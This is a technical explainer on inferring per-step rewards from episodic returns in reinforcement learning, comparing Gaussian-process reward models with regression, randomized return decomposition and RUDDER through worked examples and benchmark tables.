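# Gaussian-process reward models with correlated per-step rewards in reinforcement learning

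## Inferring a reward for every step from one score per episode

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The problem is harder when the agent gets only one score for the whole sequence and no feedback on individual decisions. A Gaussian-process reward model uses that score to estimate a reward for every decision, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar decisions in similar situations earn similar rewards.

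At step t the agent observes a state sₜ (for a simulated robot, its joint angles and velocities) and takes an action aₜ (the torques on its motors). The environment then moves to a new state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. In the standard setting, a reward follows each action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains this setting for newcomers.

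In the episodic setting, the agent acts for T steps without receiving per-step rewards, then gets a single number at the end, the episodic return R. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) gives the example of manufacturing an aircraft component, which inspectors can judge only when the whole process is over. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) points out that the same setting arises when a human judge is willing to grade a whole drive but not every moment of it.

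### Why one late score makes learning slow

Most algorithms estimate action values. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next step. When the only reward comes at the end, earlier estimates are updated from later ones that are still wrong, so corrections spread backwards slowly. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to remove this bias grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo learning instead averages complete returns, so each estimate is affected by the randomness of all later steps.

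Delaying all reward until the end of an episode can greatly reduce performance. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) did this in two locomotion tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator and standard benchmark. TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, scored 235 on Hopper (a one-legged robot) and −123 on Half-Cheetah (a two-legged runner). When they spread the return over the steps of the episode, TD3 scored 2,981 and 6,844. Soft Actor-Critic, another standard algorithm, reached only 626 and −42 with the delayed reward, even when it used ten-step returns to look further ahead.

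Reward redistribution is the general name for methods that replace the single score at the end of an episode with an estimated reward for every step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from these estimates.

### What a return can and cannot fix

Redistribution needs some link between the score and the steps. The usual one is the additive assumption, that the return is the sum of per-step rewards the agent never sees:

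R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, assume that an episode's score exactly equals the sum of its per-step rewards. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, assume this only approximately. The assumption fits scores that accumulate, such as the distance a robot has run or the number of products a plant has made. It fits badly when the score depends on a combination of events, as in a task that gives a reward only if the agent both finds a key and opens a door, unless the state records whether the agent already holds the key. Without the assumption, if the score can be any function of the trajectory, Ren and colleagues note that the agent may in the worst case have to try every possible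 trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

Even when the assumption holds exactly, an episode's return does not determine its per-step rewards. If a three-step episode has return 6, the rewards could be (2, 2, 2), (6, 0, 0), (0, 0, 6) or (10, −4, 0). The equation r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 6 leaves two of the three rewards free, and for an episode of T steps, T − 1 rewards are free.

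More episodes help if they revisit the same state-action pairs. Call the three pairs A, B and C. Suppose a second episode visits A once and B twice and returns 5, and a third visits A twice and C once and also returns 5. The three episodes give three equations in three unknowns, and the only solution is a reward of 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Efroni and colleagues build on this linear system, in which each row counts one episode's visits to each pair. If two pairs always occur together, their rewards can't be separated, however many episodes the agent collects.

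A robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits the same state-action pair twice, so a hundred episodes of a thousand steps give a hundred equations for a hundred thousand unknown rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. *SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same ambiguity and uses cues from the robot's movement to narrow it. The returns alone cannot determine how to divide the reward among steps, so the methods differ mainly in what other information or assumptions they add.

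### Trivial reward solutions

Some splits match the returns but are of little use. Xiao and Yu claim that their method guards against "trivial solutions" but don't define the term. The closest thing to a definition is a remark by Ren and colleagues about solutions that minimise the fitting error but do little to guide the policy. Here, a trivial reward solution is a per-step reward that reproduces the returns but carries little information about which steps mattered. Most of what follows concerns two cases. One gives every step an equal share, (2, 2, 2) in the example, and the other gives all the credit to one recognisable step, as in (6, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 6).

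An equal share gives every action in an episode the same credit, so it can't distinguish between actions within one episode, but averaging over many episodes can work well. Gangwani and colleagues give an example with two decisions, first a₁ or a₂, then a₃ or a₄. The combination a₁a₄ returns 3 and the other three combinations return 1. If the agent tries all four equally often and credits each action with the average return of the episodes that contain it, a₁ gets 2 against 1 for a₂, and a₄ gets 2 against 1 for a₃, so the better action has the higher average at both decisions. These four returns are not additive, so the averaging does not depend on that assumption. This method produced the scores of 2,981 on Hopper and 6,844 on Half-Cheetah.

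Averaging can mislead when certain actions always occur together. In a modified version of the example, a₁ is worth 1, a₄ is worth 2 and the other two actions are worth nothing. The stored episodes contain only a₁a₃, from an early policy, and a₂a₄, from a later one. Their returns are 1 and 2, so a₂ has a higher average than a₁ even though a₁ is the better action. An agent that follows the averages keeps choosing a₂a₄, which returns 2, instead of a₁a₄, which would return 3. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that "deceptive" rewards can hold an agent in a local optimum if its experience gets stuck in one region. Sharing the return equally also does not distinguish between actions when all episodes of the same length score alike, because every action then gets the same reward.

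Putting all the credit on the last step, (0, 0, 6), restores the original problem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, when returns are undiscounted, any redistribution that preserves the return of every episode keeps the same optimal policies, so the only harm is slower learning. That conclusion may not hold for the algorithms in these experiments, because they discount later rewards, typically by a factor of 0.99 per step. At that rate, a reward a thousand steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004.

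A learned reward model can end up with this solution without anyone intending it. If the last state of a running task shows how far the robot got, the model can predict the return from that state alone and assign zero reward to every earlier step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe this as "explaining away", where later states get the credit that belongs to the earlier actions that produced them.

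The split (6, 0, 0) can be worse or exactly right depending on the task, so its numbers alone do not show whether it is trivial. If every episode starts from a slightly different state, a flexible model can memorise one return per starting state, match all the data, and give the later actions no reward. Lin and colleagues' test for whether this matters is whether the resulting error in the action values depends only on the state. Such an error does not change the optimal policy, because it shifts the values of all the actions available in that state by the same amount. Zero rewards for the later actions fail this test if those actions affect the return, but pass it if the first action alone determines the outcome, as in a small example that Pignatelli and colleagues use to explain credit. In that case, (6, 0, 0) is the correct answer.

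### A Gaussian process as a prior over rewards

A Gaussian-process model combines the returns with the assumption that nearby state-action pairs have similar rewards, so evidence about one pair's reward is also evidence about the rewards of pairs near it.

Benchmarks give some support to the assumption that similar states and actions earn similar rewards. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, measured the correlation between the true rewards at consecutive steps in eleven environments. It was 0.92 in Hopper, 0.91 in Swimmer and 0.54 in HalfCheetah, but 0.01 in Reacher (an arm that moves to a target) and −0.13 in LunarLander. This evidence is indirect because it compares steps that are close in time, which may not have similar states and actions. For a walking robot, though, consecutive time steps usually do. The low correlations suggest that the assumption will not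 suit every task.

A Gaussian process (GP) makes the idea precise. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its defining property, in the account of Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. As a prior, that is, a statement of what is plausible before any data, it needs two ingredients. The mean function μ(s, a) gives the expected reward of each pair. The kernel k gives the covariance between the rewards of any two pairs. Over one trajectory the rewards then form a vector

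r ~ N(μ, K), with Kᵢⱼ = k((sᵢ, aᵢ), (sⱼ, aⱼ)).

In the three-step episode, suppose that the mean is zero, every variance is 1, and steps 1 and 2 are similar enough for their rewards to have correlation 0.9, while step 3 is unrelated to both. The prior density of a split falls as rᵀK⁻¹r rises. This quantity is 8.2 for (2, 2, 2), 36 for (0, 0, 6) and 189 for (6, 0, 0). Without correlations, it would be 12, 36 and 36. The kernel therefore makes the equal split more plausible, and makes it very implausible that one of two similar steps earned everything and the other nothing. It has no effect on (0, 0, 6), because the credited step has no similar neighbour, so correlation alone does not prevent every trivial solution.

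The kernels in this literature depend on the distance d between two state-action pairs, each written as one vector. Their two shared parameters are the signal variance σ_f², which sets how far rewards typically deviate from the mean function, and the length scale ℓ, which sets how far apart two pairs can be and still have correlated rewards. Since one ℓ covers all coordinates, a velocity that ranges over tens will contribute far more to d than a joint angle that ranges over one or two, unless the coordinates are rescaled first.

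| Kernel | Formula | Correlation at d = ℓ, 2ℓ, 3ℓ | Reward it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function (RBF) | σ_f² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²) | 0.61, 0.14, 0.01 | Varies gently everywhere |
| Matérn 3/2 | σ_f² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ) | 0.48, 0.14, 0.03 | Continuous, with abrupt changes of slope |
| Rational quadratic | σ_f² (1 + d² / 2αℓ²)^(−α) | 0.67, 0.33, 0.18 (for α = 1) | Fine detail on top of broad trends |

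Xiao and Yu try the RBF, Matérn 3/2 and rational quadratic kernels. Functions drawn with the RBF kernel are infinitely differentiable, which is a strong assumption for a reward that may drop sharply when a robot falls over. Functions drawn with the Matérn 3/2 kernel are differentiable only once. The rational quadratic kernel is a mixture of RBF kernels with many length scales. Its parameter α controls how widely those length scales are spread, and the kernel approaches the RBF kernel as α grows.

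One more parameter, the noise variance σ_ε², allows for observed rewards that scatter around the underlying function. It adds to the diagonal of K and gives K_σ = K + σ_ε²I, where I is the identity matrix. Given a vector y of noisy rewards for the T steps, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(y) = −½ (y − μ)ᵀ K_σ⁻¹ (y − μ) − ½ log det K_σ − (T/2) log 2π

This is the log of the density that the model assigns to y after averaging over the reward functions the prior allows. The first term measures fit. The second, which Xiao and Yu call the Occam factor, penalises flexibility. With a short length scale, the function can match almost any y, so the model spreads its probability over many patterns and assigns little density to each. Maximising the sum of the terms therefore sets ℓ, σ_f² and σ_ε² from data instead of by hand.

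In the episodic setting, the per-step rewards y are unobserved. One solution is to condition the process directly on the return, since a sum of jointly Gaussian rewards is also Gaussian. Xiao and Yu's method, GP-LRR, instead uses the return to construct a proxy for each step's reward and substitutes these proxies for y.

Gaussian processes are called nonparametric even though they have parameters. The term means that the reward function does not have to belong to a family with a fixed number of adjustable coefficients, such as straight lines or neural networks of a given size. The kernel's few parameters control how smooth and how variable the function is, and the data determine its shape, in more detail as more data come in. The term only partly fits GP-LRR, because its mean function μ is a neural network with a fixed number of weights, and the agent receives that network's output as its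 reward.

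## Regression without correlations and what it assumes

Most reward redistribution methods do not use a Gaussian process. The simplest ones fit a reward function r_θ(s, a), usually a neural network with weights θ, so that the predicted rewards of each stored episode add up to its return. The return error δ is the observed return minus the sum of the predictions:

δ = R − [r_θ(s₁, a₁) + … + r_θ(s_T, a_T)]

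The loss in independent-reward regression is the average of δ² over the stored episodes. The name means only that the loss contains no covariance between the rewards of different steps, although critics say the method assumes more.

### One error signal for the whole episode

The derivative of δ² with respect to a single predicted reward is −2δ, and it is the same for every step. The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore

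∇δ² = −2δ [∇r_θ(s₁, a₁) + … + ∇r_θ(s_T, a_T)]

If the predictions add up to too little, the loss pushes them all up equally. The error signal doesn't show which step's prediction was wrong.

For example, the reward model can be a lookup table with one adjustable number per state-action pair. Each pair occurs once in the three-step episode with return 6, so a gradient step changes all three entries by the same amount. Training ends at (2, 2, 2) if the entries start at (0, 0, 0), and at (4, 1, 1) if they start at (3, 0, 0). Training on this episode alone never changes the differences between the entries, so information about which step mattered has to come from episodes with a different mix of pairs.

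For a finite set of pairs, Efroni and colleagues solve the regression in closed form instead of by gradient steps. They add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared rewards, which makes the answer unique when the returns don't determine every reward. If the three-step episode is the only data, the answer is 6/(3 + λ) for every step, which is again an equal share, slightly shrunk towards zero.

### Equal shares and random subsets

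Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), by Gangwani and colleagues, averages returns instead of fitting a regression. It rescales the returns so that the worst episode so far counts as 0 and the best as 1, then sets each state-action pair's reward to the average rescaled return of the past episodes that contained it. These rewards don't add up to the return, but Gangwani and colleagues argue that only their relative sizes matter. For a simulated robot, which almost never repeats a pair exactly, IRCR gives every step the rescaled return of its own episode. The network that estimates action values then does the averaging, because it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

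Randomized return decomposition (RRD), by Ren and colleagues, lies between IRCR and full regression. Full regression evaluates the reward network 1,000 times to compute one value of δ for a 1,000-step episode. RRD instead draws K of the T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards, and multiplies the sum by T/K to estimate the total. Its loss is the squared difference between the return and this estimate. Ren and colleagues use K = 64 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

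The shortcut changes what the model learns. Every step has the same chance of entering the sample, so the estimated total is correct on average, but it varies from one draw to the next. The expected square of a random error equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Applying the standard variance formula for sampling without replacement gives

expected RRD loss = δ² + T² V × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

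where V is the variance of the T predicted rewards within the episode. Ren and colleagues prove this decomposition and treat the second term as a regulariser. It is zero when all the predicted rewards in an episode are equal, and it grows as they spread apart.

In the three-step episode with K = 1, the split (6, 0, 0) has no return error, so its entire expected squared error is penalty. If RRD draws the first step, it estimates a total of 3 × 6 = 18, and the squared error is 144. If it draws either of the other steps, it estimates 0, and the squared error is 36. The average over the three steps is 72. The split (2, 2, 2) has no penalty because RRD estimates 6 whichever step it draws. The penalty for (6, 0, 0) falls to 18 with K = 2 and disappears with K = 3.

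RRD therefore favours equal shares, and it can do so even when the returns are enough to determine the true rewards. The earlier episodes ABC, ABB and AAC, with returns 6, 5 and 5, are such a case. Minimising the expected RRD loss on them with a lookup table gives:

| Steps drawn per episode | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 (full regression) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
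| K = 2 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| K = 1 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.83 |

The order stays the same, but the differences shrink sharply. With K = 1, each pair's reward is the average of R/T over all its visits, which is IRCR without the rescaling. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* that IRCR and RRD both assume that all steps contribute equally. That claim is too strong for RRD when K is above 1, because the penalty then only favours equal shares and the returns can outweigh it.

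With T = 1,000 and K = 64, the setting Ren and colleagues use, the penalty is still substantial, at about 14,600 times V. If the true rewards have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the correct reward function incurs the same loss as an error of 121 in predicting a return of 1,000.

RRD's penalty also differs from a kernel in ignoring which steps resemble each other. The penalty is 72 for both (0, 0, 6) and (6, 0, 0), but the kernel in the earlier example made (6, 0, 0) much less plausible than (0, 0, 6).

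### RUDDER: rewards from changes in a prediction

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, also uses regression on the return. It trains an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. After each step, the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode from what has happened so far. The reward for a step is how much the prediction changes when the LSTM reads that step.

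Suppose an agent must find a key and then open a door, and the return is 6 if it succeeds. The LSTM might predict 1 after an uneventful first step, 4 once the agent has the key, and 5.5 once the door is open. The rewards are then 1, 3 and 1.5. They add up to the final prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. RUDDER adds the remaining 0.5 as a correction at the end, so the total matches the observed return.

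This only works if the early predictions are good. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives a version of the loss that combines the squared error of the final prediction with a weighted average of the squared errors after every step. The second term trains each early prediction towards the expected return given the episode so far, so the change in prediction approximates the difference between consecutive action values. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that when the redistributed rewards equal these differences exactly, the expected future reward is zero, so an action's value can be estimated by averaging its immediate reward.

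RUDDER's LSTM reads differences between consecutive state-action pairs instead of the pairs themselves. This prevents explaining away, where the last state gets all the credit, because a final state that records the robot's total progress no longer reveals the whole return. Using a recurrent network also reduces the effect of prediction errors. An ordinary network would have to predict the return afresh at every step, and each change in its error would look like a reward. Consecutive LSTM predictions share the same memory, so their errors are usually highly correlated and largely cancel when RUDDER subtracts one from the next. The drawback is that the network has to process long sequences. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs struggle with extremely long ones, and in their experiments on Atari video games they cut the sequences into chunks of 500 frames.

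### What "independent rewards" could mean

Xiao and Yu object that earlier methods treat rewards as "isolated, independent signals", and Xiao and Jiao make a similar objection. Independence could mean four different things, not all of which squared-error regression assumes: the noise in the rewards is independent from step to step, one pair's reward carries no information about another's, successive rewards in an episode are uncorrelated, or a step's reward does not depend on earlier steps.

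Noise is independent if, given the state-action pairs, the rewards' deviations from their expected values are unrelated to one another. Efroni and colleagues use this assumption to bound the error of their estimates, but the least-squares loss doesn't require it. Least squares estimates the expected return, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even if the terms are correlated. Positively correlated noise would make the estimates less precise but wouldn't bias them. Xiao and Yu's own model also has independent noise, because σ_ε² appears only on the diagonal of K_σ.

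Depending on the reward function being fitted, one state-action pair's reward may carry information about another's, but in a lookup table it doesn't. Efroni and colleagues' penalty, with weight λ, gives the same estimate as a Gaussian prior with independent entries when λ equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

A neural network is different, because all its predictions depend on the same weights. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the prediction for step i with respect to the weights. After a small gradient step of size η, that prediction changes by approximately

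2ηδ (gᵢ·g₁ + gᵢ·g₂ + … + gᵢ·g_T)

The inner product gᵢ·gⱼ measures how much a change made for step j also changes the prediction for step i, and it is typically large when the two inputs are similar. These inner products act as a kernel. For example, a linear model might have inner products of 1 for each step with itself, 0.9 between steps 1 and 2, and 0 between step 3 and the others. If all predictions start at zero, gradient descent on the three-step episode ends at (2.375, 2.375, 1.25) instead of (2, 2, 2). Steps 1 and 2 receive a larger share of the return because a change made for either one also raises the prediction for the other.

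Xiao and Yu prove that their objective reduces to the squared return error when K is the identity matrix and the noise is zero, and they take this to show that regression has no correlation structure. But K describes only deviations from the mean function, which is itself a neural network that links its predictions for similar steps. Their argument is therefore sound for a lookup table but overstated for a network. A Gaussian process adds an explicit statement of how similar two rewards should be, with a length scale that can be fitted and an uncertainty for each estimate. In a network, the strength of the links between predictions depends on the architecture and changes during training.

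### Correlation between successive rewards

Xiao and Jiao support their objection with the correlations between consecutive rewards mentioned earlier, known as lag-1 autocorrelations. The full set covers eleven tasks:

| Task | Lag-1 autocorrelation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanoidStandup | 0.97 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Hopper | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Swimmer | 0.91 | 0.91 to 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.87 to 0.88 |
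| Humanoid | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Ant | 0.55 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Pusher | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Reacher | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| LunarLander | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

The high autocorrelations are real, but they are consistent with what regression assumes. If the reward is a fixed function of the state and action, and the state changes slowly, successive rewards will be correlated even without correlated noise. For example, the documentation of Gym, a library of standard test tasks, gives Hopper's reward as a formula made up of a fixed bonus while the robot is healthy, a term for forward speed and a penalty for using the motors. A step lasts 0.008 seconds by default, so the speed usually changes little between steps. A regression that recovered this formula would reproduce the autocorrelation exactly.

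To show that regression misses something, a paper would have to subtract the best possible function of the current state and action from the rewards and find that the residuals are correlated. Neither paper reports this test. In these simulators the residuals are probably small, since the state and action almost entirely determine the reward.

The autocorrelations also depend on the agent's policy. Xiao and Jiao don't name the policy they used, while Xiao and Yu's plot for HalfCheetah uses a random one. Under a random policy, a penalty on large motor torques would jump from step to step even though it is a smooth function of the action. A low autocorrelation is therefore weak evidence against a kernel over states and actions, just as a high one is weak evidence against regression.

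Xiao and Jiao ran their method on six of the eleven tasks, all with autocorrelations of at least 0.30. They acknowledge that they did not test it on tasks with minimal correlation, and expect that simpler methods may do as well there. Without such tasks, their experiments cannot show whether the autocorrelation causes the difference in performance.

### Rewards that depend on other steps

Regression with r_θ(s, a) assumes that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record whether the agent holds the key, for example, the model has to give opening the door the same reward either way. Xiao and Jiao include this restriction in their objection, but a Gaussian process over state-action pairs has it too. Its kernel relates the rewards of different pairs, yet each pair still has one reward, however the agent reached it.

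RUDDER drops the restriction, since the LSTM's memory can record that the agent has the key. In theory, its optimal reward depends on the previous state-action pair as well as the current one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues do assume that the LSTM's inputs, which are differences, are statistically independent, so that later differences do not store the contributions of earlier ones.

Recent work extends the idea to other kinds of sequence. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's rule to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It divides the reasoning into segments and rewards each one by the change in the expected final score, which it estimates using a small set of reference answers. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward backwards through a graph that links each event to the earlier events that explain it. The reward stops moving when it reaches a depth limit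 or an event with no eligible predecessor, or when the amount falls below a threshold. The total reward stays the same throughout.

Tang and colleagues let a step's reward depend on later steps as well as earlier ones. They divide a trajectory into "bags" of consecutive steps, with one observed reward per bag. A bag of one step is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a bag that covers the whole trajectory is the episodic setting. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its first part reads the state-action pairs in order and produces a vector for each step. An attention layer then computes a value for every step in the bag, and the reward of step t is a weighted average of all these values:

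r̂ₜ = wₜ₁v₁ + wₜ₂v₂ + … + wₜₙvₙ

The weights are positive, add up to 1, and depend on how well the vector for step t matches the vectors for the other steps. The model can therefore assign a high reward to opening the door in a bag where the agent found the key, and a low reward in a bag where it didn't. Tang and colleagues also train the model to predict the next state, so that it learns how the environment works as well as how to divide the reward.

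If rewards are assigned using later steps, the same action in the same state can receive different rewards depending on what happened afterwards. This variation acts as noise in learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered ways of assigning credit that use later information and preferred changes in prediction because the alternatives tend to produce rewards with high variance.

Context also doesn't determine how to divide the return. Tang and colleagues still fit their model by minimizing the squared difference between a bag's reward and the sum of its predicted rewards, so every predicted reward in a bag receives the same error signal. If all the attention weights are equal, every step gets the same average, and the model fits the bag's reward perfectly by dividing it equally among the steps.

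## Exact conditioning of correlated rewards on the observed return

Once the agent has observed some returns, the standard rules for conditioning jointly Gaussian variables give the updated distribution over per-step rewards as a formula, with no training loop. *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* (Azizsoltani, Kim and colleagues, 2019) applied those rules to reinforcement learning. *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues, 2021) later called the method InferGP.

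### The model

Suppose the agent has stored m episodes with N steps in total. InferGP stacks the unseen rewards of all N steps in one vector r and the m returns in another vector R, and relates them by

R = D r + ε

The matrix D has one row per episode and one column per step. Each row is zero except in the columns of that episode's own steps, where the entries are all 1 if the return is a plain sum, or 1, γ, γ² and so on if the return discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. The vector ε has one entry per return, and its entries are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_R².

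The prior is r ~ N(μ, C). The kernel gives the entries of the N × N matrix C, which contains the matrix K of each trajectory as a block on its diagonal. The other blocks contain the covariances between steps of different trajectories. Azizsoltani and colleagues allow any positive-definite kernel and choose μ and C from prior knowledge of the task.

Using one noise variance for every return is a simplification. If noise with variance σ_ε² entered independently at each step, the undiscounted return of a T-step episode would have noise variance Tσ_ε². Hospital stays in one of the datasets average about 34 hourly records but can have as many as 507, so the returns from the longest stays would then be far noisier than the return from a typical stay.

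### Deriving the posterior

A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. *Active Learning for Regression with Aggregated Outputs* (2022) uses this fact for the same kind of data. Each return is a weighted sum of per-step rewards plus Gaussian noise, so the rewards r and the returns R are jointly Gaussian. The returns have mean Dμ and covariance D C Dᵀ + σ_R² I, and the covariance of the rewards with the returns is C Dᵀ.

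Now predict r by μ + G(R − Dμ) for some matrix G. The prediction error is uncorrelated with R when

C Dᵀ = G (D C Dᵀ + σ_R² I)

and solving this for G gives C Dᵀ (D C Dᵀ + σ_R² I)⁻¹. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so observing R does not change the distribution of the remaining error. The posterior therefore has

mean: μ + C Dᵀ (D C Dᵀ + σ_R² I)⁻¹ (R − Dμ)

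covariance: C − C Dᵀ (D C Dᵀ + σ_R² I)⁻¹ D C

The formula for the mean is easiest to read from right to left. R − Dμ contains each episode's return error δ under the prior mean. The inverse matrix scales these errors down according to how much the returns were expected to vary, and keeps evidence shared by episodes with similar steps from counting twice. C Dᵀ then spreads the result over the steps. Its entry for a given step and episode is the sum of that step's covariances with all the steps of the episode, discounted if D includes discounting. A step's estimated reward can therefore rise or fall because of any episode that contained similar steps, even one that did not include the step itself. Far from all the data, the covariances vanish and the estimate stays at μ.

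The posterior covariance is the prior covariance minus a term that doesn't depend on the observed return R. Once the kernel and noise are fixed, the uncertainty therefore depends only on which steps the agent took. Two episodes with identical steps reduce the variance by the same amount whether their returns agree or contradict each other.

### One episode: credit follows similarity

For a single undiscounted episode, the posterior mean of step i simplifies to

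μᵢ + δ × (sum of row i of K) / (sum of all entries of K + σ_R²)

In the three-step episode with return 6, the rewards have zero prior mean and unit variances, and there is no noise. Steps 1 and 2 have correlation 0.8, and step 3 is uncorrelated with both. The row sums of K are 1.8, 1.8 and 1, which total 4.6, so step 1 has a posterior mean reward of 6 × 1.8/4.6, or about 2.35.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
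|---|---|---|---|
| Mean without correlation | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean with correlation 0.8 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Variance without correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Variance with correlation 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The correlation between the rewards of steps 1 and 2 lowers their posterior variances and raises that of step 3. Because the first two rewards tend to rise and fall together, their sum has prior variance 3.6, out of 4.6 for the whole return. The return therefore mostly measures that sum and is less informative about step 3. The rewards are also correlated in the posterior, which the three variances don't show. Since the total is fixed at 6, if step 1 earned more than its estimate, the other two steps together must have earned less than theirs. The posterior correlation between steps 1 and 3 is −0.81.

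With noise, the estimates no longer have to add up to the return. If σ_R² is 1, they shrink to 1.93, 1.93 and 1.07, and the remaining 1.07 of the return is the estimated noise.

When both start from zero, a Gaussian process without observation noise and a linear model with the same inner products split the return in the same way. With correlation 0.9, the formula for the posterior mean gives (2.375, 2.375, 1.25), which is exactly where gradient descent ended in the earlier linear-model example.

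Steps 1 and 2 receive more credit only because they resemble each other, so a small change in the reward they nearly share has a large effect on the total. Nothing in this example shows that they mattered more. The same effect can give most of the credit to the wrong steps. Suppose an episode has ten steps and returns 10, and nine of the steps are practically identical while the tenth is unlike the others. With correlation 1 among the nine, each of them gets 1.10 and the tenth gets 0.12. If the nine steps were spent walking down a corridor and the tenth was finding a key, the tenth should have received more credit than the others.

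### Two episodes: correlation in place of a repeated visit

A second episode can correct such a split. Suppose one episode has steps a and b and a return of 2, and another has steps a′ and c and a return of 0. Steps a and a′ are nearly the same state-action pair, and their rewards have correlation 0.9. No other rewards are correlated. The mean, variances and noise are as before.

The covariance matrix of the two returns has 2 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Multiplying its inverse by the return errors (2, 0) gives a weight of 1.25 for the first episode and −0.56 for the second. The second weight is negative even though that episode scored exactly its prior mean of 0. After a return of 2 in the first episode, the shared situation raises the expected return of the second to 0.9, so a return of 0 is disappointing. The posterior means follow from these weights:

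| Correlation of a and a′ | a | b | a′ | c | b minus c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 2.00 |

The agent took nearly the same action in nearly the same situation twice, at steps a and a′, followed by b in one case and c in the other. Nearly all of the difference of 2 between the returns should therefore come from b and c. If the rewards at a and a′ are modeled as uncorrelated, half of the difference is attributed to those two steps. With a correlation of 0.9, the estimated gap between the rewards at b and c is 1.82, close to the 2.00 it would be if a and a′ were identical.

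Correlation helps mainly between episodes, where it lets one return affect how the model splits another, even when no pair repeats exactly. Within one episode, it only redistributes credit according to the prior. The prior still determines whatever the returns leave open. Even with correlation 1, the example has two equations for three unknown rewards, and the value of 0.67 for a comes from the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Azizsoltani and colleagues encountered this limit in a small grid world, where the error of the inferred rewards stopped falling after about 100 episodes. They attribute this to states that offer only one action, where the data can't determine how to divide the reward.

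Materials scientists use the same construction to estimate the energy of single atoms. Their quantum-mechanical calculations provide the total energy of a group of atoms but not each atom's share. *Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials for Structural and Defect Properties of YBa₂Cu₃O₇₋δ* (2025) gives the covariance between two totals as a double sum of kernel values over all pairs of atoms, one from each group. An entry of D C Dᵀ is the same double sum over the steps of two episodes. The atomic problem is easier in one respect, because the calculations also provide the forces on the atoms, which are sums of derivatives of the local energies, whereas a reinforcement learning episode provides only its return.

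### Small discrete problems: least squares on visit counts

In a small discrete problem, the agent does return to the same pairs, and a kernel that is 1 for identical pairs and 0 for all others already links the episodes. This is the independent prior that reproduces the regularised least squares of Efroni and colleagues. If X is their matrix of visit counts, with a column for each of the n possible state-action pairs, and λ equals the noise variance, the estimated rewards with zero prior mean are

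Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹ R = (Xᵀ X + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ R

The left side inverts a matrix with one row per episode, as InferGP does, while the right side inverts one with a row per state-action pair. The right side takes far less computation when the agent plays many episodes in a small world. The grid world of Sanz Ausin and colleagues has 14 × 7 cells and three actions, so n is at most 294. Updating the inverse after a new episode then takes on the order of n² operations, or about 86,000, regardless of how many episodes came before. The estimate also requires no model of how actions change the state, because X records the visits that happened.

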